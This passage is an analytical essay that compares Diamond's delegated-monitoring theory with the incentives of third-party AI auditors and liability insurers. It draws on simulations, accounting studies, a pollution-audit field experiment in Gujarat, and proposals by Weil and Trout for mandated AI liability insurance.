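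Withdrawing an auditor's payment when the firms it audits are unsafe does encourage good auditing, because firms with good auditors are safe and those with poor auditors aren't. The payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of good auditing, but Bova et al. use 1.2 so that auditors learn faster.

All of this comes from a simulation that uses no data from real audits. In it, auditors and firms (50 of each in the main version) tend to copy peers that are doing better. Even in the simulation, some auditors continue to do poor work. Firms sometimes start behaving safely whatever kind of auditor they have. A poor auditor then has no unsafe behaviour to miss, so it keeps the full 1.2, while a good one nets only 0.2. Auditing gets worse, and eventually unsafe behaviour returns.

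Bounties can also undermine the better scheme when the government combines the two. The combination can still work if bounties make up 10% of the incentive, but it collapses at 20%. Bova et al. warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives the highest ratings to auditors who expose the most unsafe firms. This is awkward for gatekeeper theory because auditors naturally prove themselves by exposing misconduct, even though the best ones may have the least misconduct to expose.

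The withdrawn payment resembles the penalty in Diamond's debt contract because both depend on a bad result, not on how hard the monitor worked. But it is much smaller, since the auditor loses only the payment while the banker loses the bank. It also wastes less, because the government gets its money back and nobody has to destroy anything.

The larger difference is that depositors know whether the bank has paid them, whereas in Bova et al.'s model the government has to find out that a firm was unsafe after its auditor missed it. The model assumes that the government always does. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability q (this extension isn't in the paper). A poor auditor can then expect to keep a fraction 1 − q of the payment, and good auditing is worthwhile only if the payment is greater than 1/q. A payment of 1.2 works only if the government discovers more than 83% of the misses.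 If it discovers half, the payment has to be more than 2.

Bova et al. accept that the government would need to know a lot about cutting-edge AI and be able to monitor the companies independently. This is harder than the job Diamond leaves to bank supervisors, who don't have to catch individual borrowers cheating.

The two models also differ in what protects a careful monitor from bad luck. A good auditor misses 40% of unsafe firms, so it could easily lose its payment without deserving to, but deterrence protects it by making its firms rarely unsafe. Diamond's banker can't use deterrence to keep projects from going badly, so it needs diversification instead. If firms stay unsafe even under good auditors, the auditor loses this protection, and at 1.2 good auditing no longer pays.

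Deterrence works less well when there are few AI firms. With 10 firms instead of 50, fewer auditors invest in good methods in the situations where society needs them, and more do so where the risks are low. The number of firms matters only because copying is more erratic in a small group. Diversification plays no part, because the model doesn't pool independent risks. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference, but Bova et al. expect it would if the model included competition between auditors.

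## Do AI auditors or AI insurers meet the model's conditions?

Sharing an auditor avoids duplicated checks in AI auditing, as it does in Diamond's model, and a shortage of experts makes the saving larger. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. That is far too few for everyone who relies on a developer's claims to hire their own team. It's much less clear that a shared auditor has the incentives that Diamond's contract gives a banker.

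### What an auditor owes

Unlike a bank, which owes its depositors money, an auditor owes its readers an opinion. A flaw that the auditor missed can stay hidden for years because nobody exploits it.

Even when harm does occur, it doesn't prove that an earlier audit was wrong. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

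Diamond's bank deals with luck by making many loans, but an auditor of frontier AI has few clients and is trying to prevent rare events. Suppose that each developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year if its auditor is careful, and a 2% chance if its auditor is careless. (These rates are hypothetical.) With five clients, whose disasters are independent, the auditors' records after ten years would look like this:

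| Auditor | Chance of no disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 61% | 39% |
| Careless | 36% | 64% |

A rule that closed any auditor whose client had a disaster would close about two in five careful auditors and spare more than a third of the careless ones. The disasters may well share causes, because developers use similar methods and an auditor that runs the same tests on every client will miss the same flaw every time. If they do, an auditor's record is even less informative about how careful the auditor is.

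The auditor's fee doesn't usually reward careful monitoring either. Brundage and colleagues endorse a rule in AEF-1, a standard from a new association of AI evaluators, that an auditor's pay shouldn't depend on its findings. The rule stops developers from buying a favourable verdict with a bonus. But it leaves the auditor with a flat fee, which gives it no reason to be careful, as in Bova et al.'s model. In Diamond's terms, the auditor's residual claim doesn't depend on monitoring.

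### Future fees as a bond

An auditor can still lose future business if it is caught going easy on a client. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the classic version of this argument, in which the future fees from an auditor's other clients act as a bond. A large audit firm has more of these fees to lose and depends less on any one client.

Here is a simple illustration, which isn't DeAngelo's own. An auditor has n equally valuable clients, and one of them will leave unless the auditor is lenient. If the auditor is honest, it keeps n − 1 clients. If it's lenient, there is a probability d that someone exposes it and it loses all its business, so it keeps n(1 − d) clients on average. Honesty pays only if

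n − 1 > n(1 − d), or n > 1/d

If the chance of exposure is 10%, an auditor needs more than ten clients to stay honest. With only four clients, the chance of exposure must be above 25%.

Unlike the borrowers in Diamond's model, these clients don't have to be independent of one another. But they all have to leave after a scandal, and they may have no other auditor to switch to if only a few are qualified.

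The same reasoning applies when clients differ in size. If one client provides a share s of the auditor's business, the auditor does better by being honest when d is greater than s. We can apply this to the limits used in financial auditing, where a client that pays more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees raises doubts about independence. Under a 15% limit, an auditor that expects exposure more than 15% of the time has no reason to give in to any client. But a firm with equal clients needs at least seven to stay within that limit, and ten to stay within 10%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few frontier developers for AI auditors to meet such limits, and suggest that these auditors may need a higher limit or other sources of income.

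They also warn about relying on a few large clients, citing the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. Enron's case shows that other income from the same client can deepen this dependence. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting for it, so it sometimes audited work it had helped design.

Some evidence from accounting goes against this warning. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied local offices of what were then the Big Five accounting firms, using 1996 data on 6,747 American companies. They looked at offices because a client that hardly matters to a global firm can matter a lot to the office that audits it. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, auditors were more likely to report that a company might not survive if it was one of the office's larger clients. Reynolds and Francis conclude that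 the auditors were protecting themselves, since the collapse of a large client does more damage to their reputation and leads to costlier lawsuits.

In *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?*, Lennox finds that large auditors' reports are better signals of financial distress, even after controlling for differences between clients. That fits DeAngelo's theory, although large auditors may also be more careful because they have more to lose in court.

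Both findings concern an opinion that can soon be checked against events. A warning about a company's survival covers the following year, and everyone can see whether the company goes bankrupt. If an AI auditor wrongly approves a developer's safeguards, the mistake may never be discovered, in which case d is small and the bond is a weak deterrent.

AI auditors also depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes something embarrassing to a developer may not get access to its next model. Having someone other than the developer pay the evaluator wouldn't solve this problem.

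A government body avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need to win the developer's next contract. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to be more involved where a few firms dominated the market, where audits were costly or used sensitive information, and where the risks to outsiders were large or uncertain. The comparison doesn't show that public auditors do better work, but Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public oversight.

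### An experiment with pollution auditors

Private auditors can also become more honest if someone changes who assigns, pays and checks them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit yearly environmental audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the study to a reformed audit system.

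The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, but 59% of them exceeded it in independent measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

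This happened despite rules that seemed strict. Auditors needed certification, which the regulator renewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

The reform made several changes at once, and most of them supplied something that Diamond's conditions call for.

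| Change | Condition it helped to supply |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool | What the auditor earns no longer depends on what it reports, the nearest thing here to a fixed obligation |
| Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, without warning | Someone can observe a default |
| In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | Careful work increases what the auditor has left, and careless work carries a penalty |

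Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution readings under the new one, so the reform did more than attract better auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

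The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks. Higher pay without checks leaves room for bribes, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

The pay rise left little room for anything like Diamond's control rent. Auditors who started taking proper measurements faced about 26,000 rupees in extra costs per audit, while average pay rose by 21,000.

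The Gujarat reform did not require auditors to have many independent clients. Diamond's bank needs many independent borrowers so that depositors can rely on the final outcome, whereas in Gujarat engineers tested the auditors' work directly by repeating their measurements. This added a second layer of monitoring. The engineers came from colleges that never audited this class of plant, so they had no such clients to please, but someone still had to choose them, pay them and trust their readings.

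Their task was also fairly easy, because they measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Some AI audit work would allow similar checks, such as rerunning a test on a model, though an opinion about a company's safety culture is much harder to repeat. To allow a rerun, the developer would have to keep the same version of the model unchanged, and Brundage and colleagues report that updates during an evaluation have already invalidated results.

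### An insurer owes money

An insurer looks more like Diamond's bank because it owes people money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in AI Frontiers that the government should therefore require developers to buy liability insurance and have insurers do the job others want to give IVOs. Weil expects developers to shop for lenient IVOs, as issuers of securities did with credit rating agencies before 2008. An insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims.

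Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which now certifies billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they lost money when buildings burned.

The insurer's obligation doesn't depend on what it has said about the developer, and claimants know whether they've received their money. The obligation is less clear-cut than a bank's obligation to depositors, because an insurer can dispute a claim and a court may have to decide what caused the harm. But the insurer has in one way a stronger incentive to monitor than the banker, because it owes more if poor monitoring leads to more harm, while a banker owes depositors the same amount regardless of how well he monitors.

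Under Weil's plan, the government would also have a manageable job. It would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard conduct rules, without having to decide which AI models are safe. This is close to the role Diamond leaves to bank supervisors.

Unlike an audit, insurance may lead a developer to take less care, because the developer no longer bears the cost of its accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, examines when insurers more than make up for this. Trout argues that insurers can contribute most where companies' existing incentives are poor. One common reason is that a company is "judgment-proof", meaning that it could cause more harm than it could pay for. Intense competition and overconfident founders can also lead to too little care. Insurers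 have less to add when the victims are mostly customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

Trout finds all these problems in frontier AI, but doesn't expect the right kind of insurance to appear on its own. He recommends a narrow mandate that covers catastrophic risks and encourages the industry to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The mandate would exclude pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they put no outsider's money at risk.

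*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes nuclear power as its model. American insurers pool their capacity to cover nuclear accidents and send specialized engineers to inspect the plants. Utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which conducts its own inspections. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

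### Does monitoring pay the insurer?

Owing money doesn't guarantee that an insurer will monitor. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) presents a model in which an insurer left to itself does no monitoring, however little monitoring costs.

The model concerns a different market, in which professional firms, such as radiology groups, use AI that sometimes makes mistakes. Competent firms have kept staff who can catch those mistakes. They prove their competence by promising to compensate clients for any that get through, and an insurer covers part of that compensation. The insurer can audit a firm to find out how competent it is.

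Suppose the insurer charges every firm a premium based on the average risk in the profession. Only competent firms make the promise, so they pay too much. An audit would reveal this and lower their premiums, so the insurer would be spending money to reduce its own income. With Bauer's example values, a perfect audit would cut the insurer's expected margin from about 0.12 to 0.01, before the cost of the audit. If the insurer already charges competent firms the right premium, auditing doesn't change its margin before that cost, so auditing only adds an expense. The firm and the insurer together would do better with some auditing, and the best amount is higher still if the benefit to clients is counted.

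Several assumptions limit what this says about frontier AI:

- The audit affects the premium but doesn't prevent any mistakes by the insured firm. Weil's insurer would make developers fix problems, and so pay fewer claims.
- The insurer can't turn anyone away. In the equilibrium that Bauer studies, every firm it covers is competent anyway, so it has no bad risks to find.
- The AI's mistakes are independent from one job to the next, and the insurer always has enough money to pay.
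- The victims are the firm's own clients, whereas Weil is mainly concerned about harm to outsiders.

Still, under the model, the insurer in Weil's proposal has to keep some of what monitoring saves. If the premium is fixed for the year, an insurer that gets a developer to improve its security keeps the saving until renewal. But Weil expects year-long policies with premiums that adjust as the developer's activities change. The faster premiums follow measured risk, the more of the saving goes to the developer. This rewards the developer for being safe but gives the insurer less reason to pay for monitoring.

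### Losses too large to insure

Insurers can also be judgment-proof. Suppose that an insurer has $10 billion of capital and covers a developer with a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster. Monitoring that halved the risk would be worth $1 billion a year to society. But the insurer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so with its premium fixed, the monitoring would save it only $50 million a year. It wouldn't spend $100 million on this monitoring, even though the benefit to society would be ten times the cost.

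Diversification doesn't solve the problem if a single loss can exceed all the insurer's capital. It would help with smaller losses, but a specialized insurer would have only a few clients, and one shared flaw could lead to claims against several of them at once. A general insurer could balance AI against unrelated risks such as fires and storms. But AI would then be a small part of its business, and the insurer might have less reason to build the expertise that makes Trout's specialist attractive.

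Weil accepts that private insurers can't cover the largest disasters. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. His proposal therefore concentrates on losses that insurers can pay. He argues that many of the precautions that reduce those losses, such as better security and containment, also make catastrophes less likely. Trout would aim the mandate at catastrophic losses, but would cap the developer's liability and have the government cover strictly uninsurable losses.

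For larger losses, Weil suggests sharing the cost among developers, as American nuclear operators do after an accident at any reactor. This would make more money available to pay each claim and give every developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. One developer's disaster would also weaken the finances of all the others. For losses too large for the developers to cover together, the government could share the cost, as it does for terrorism insurance.

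Weil says an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor for the most extreme risks. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. Someone would then have to decide whether an insurer had misjudged a disaster that hasn't happened, which is as hard as judging an auditor's opinion.
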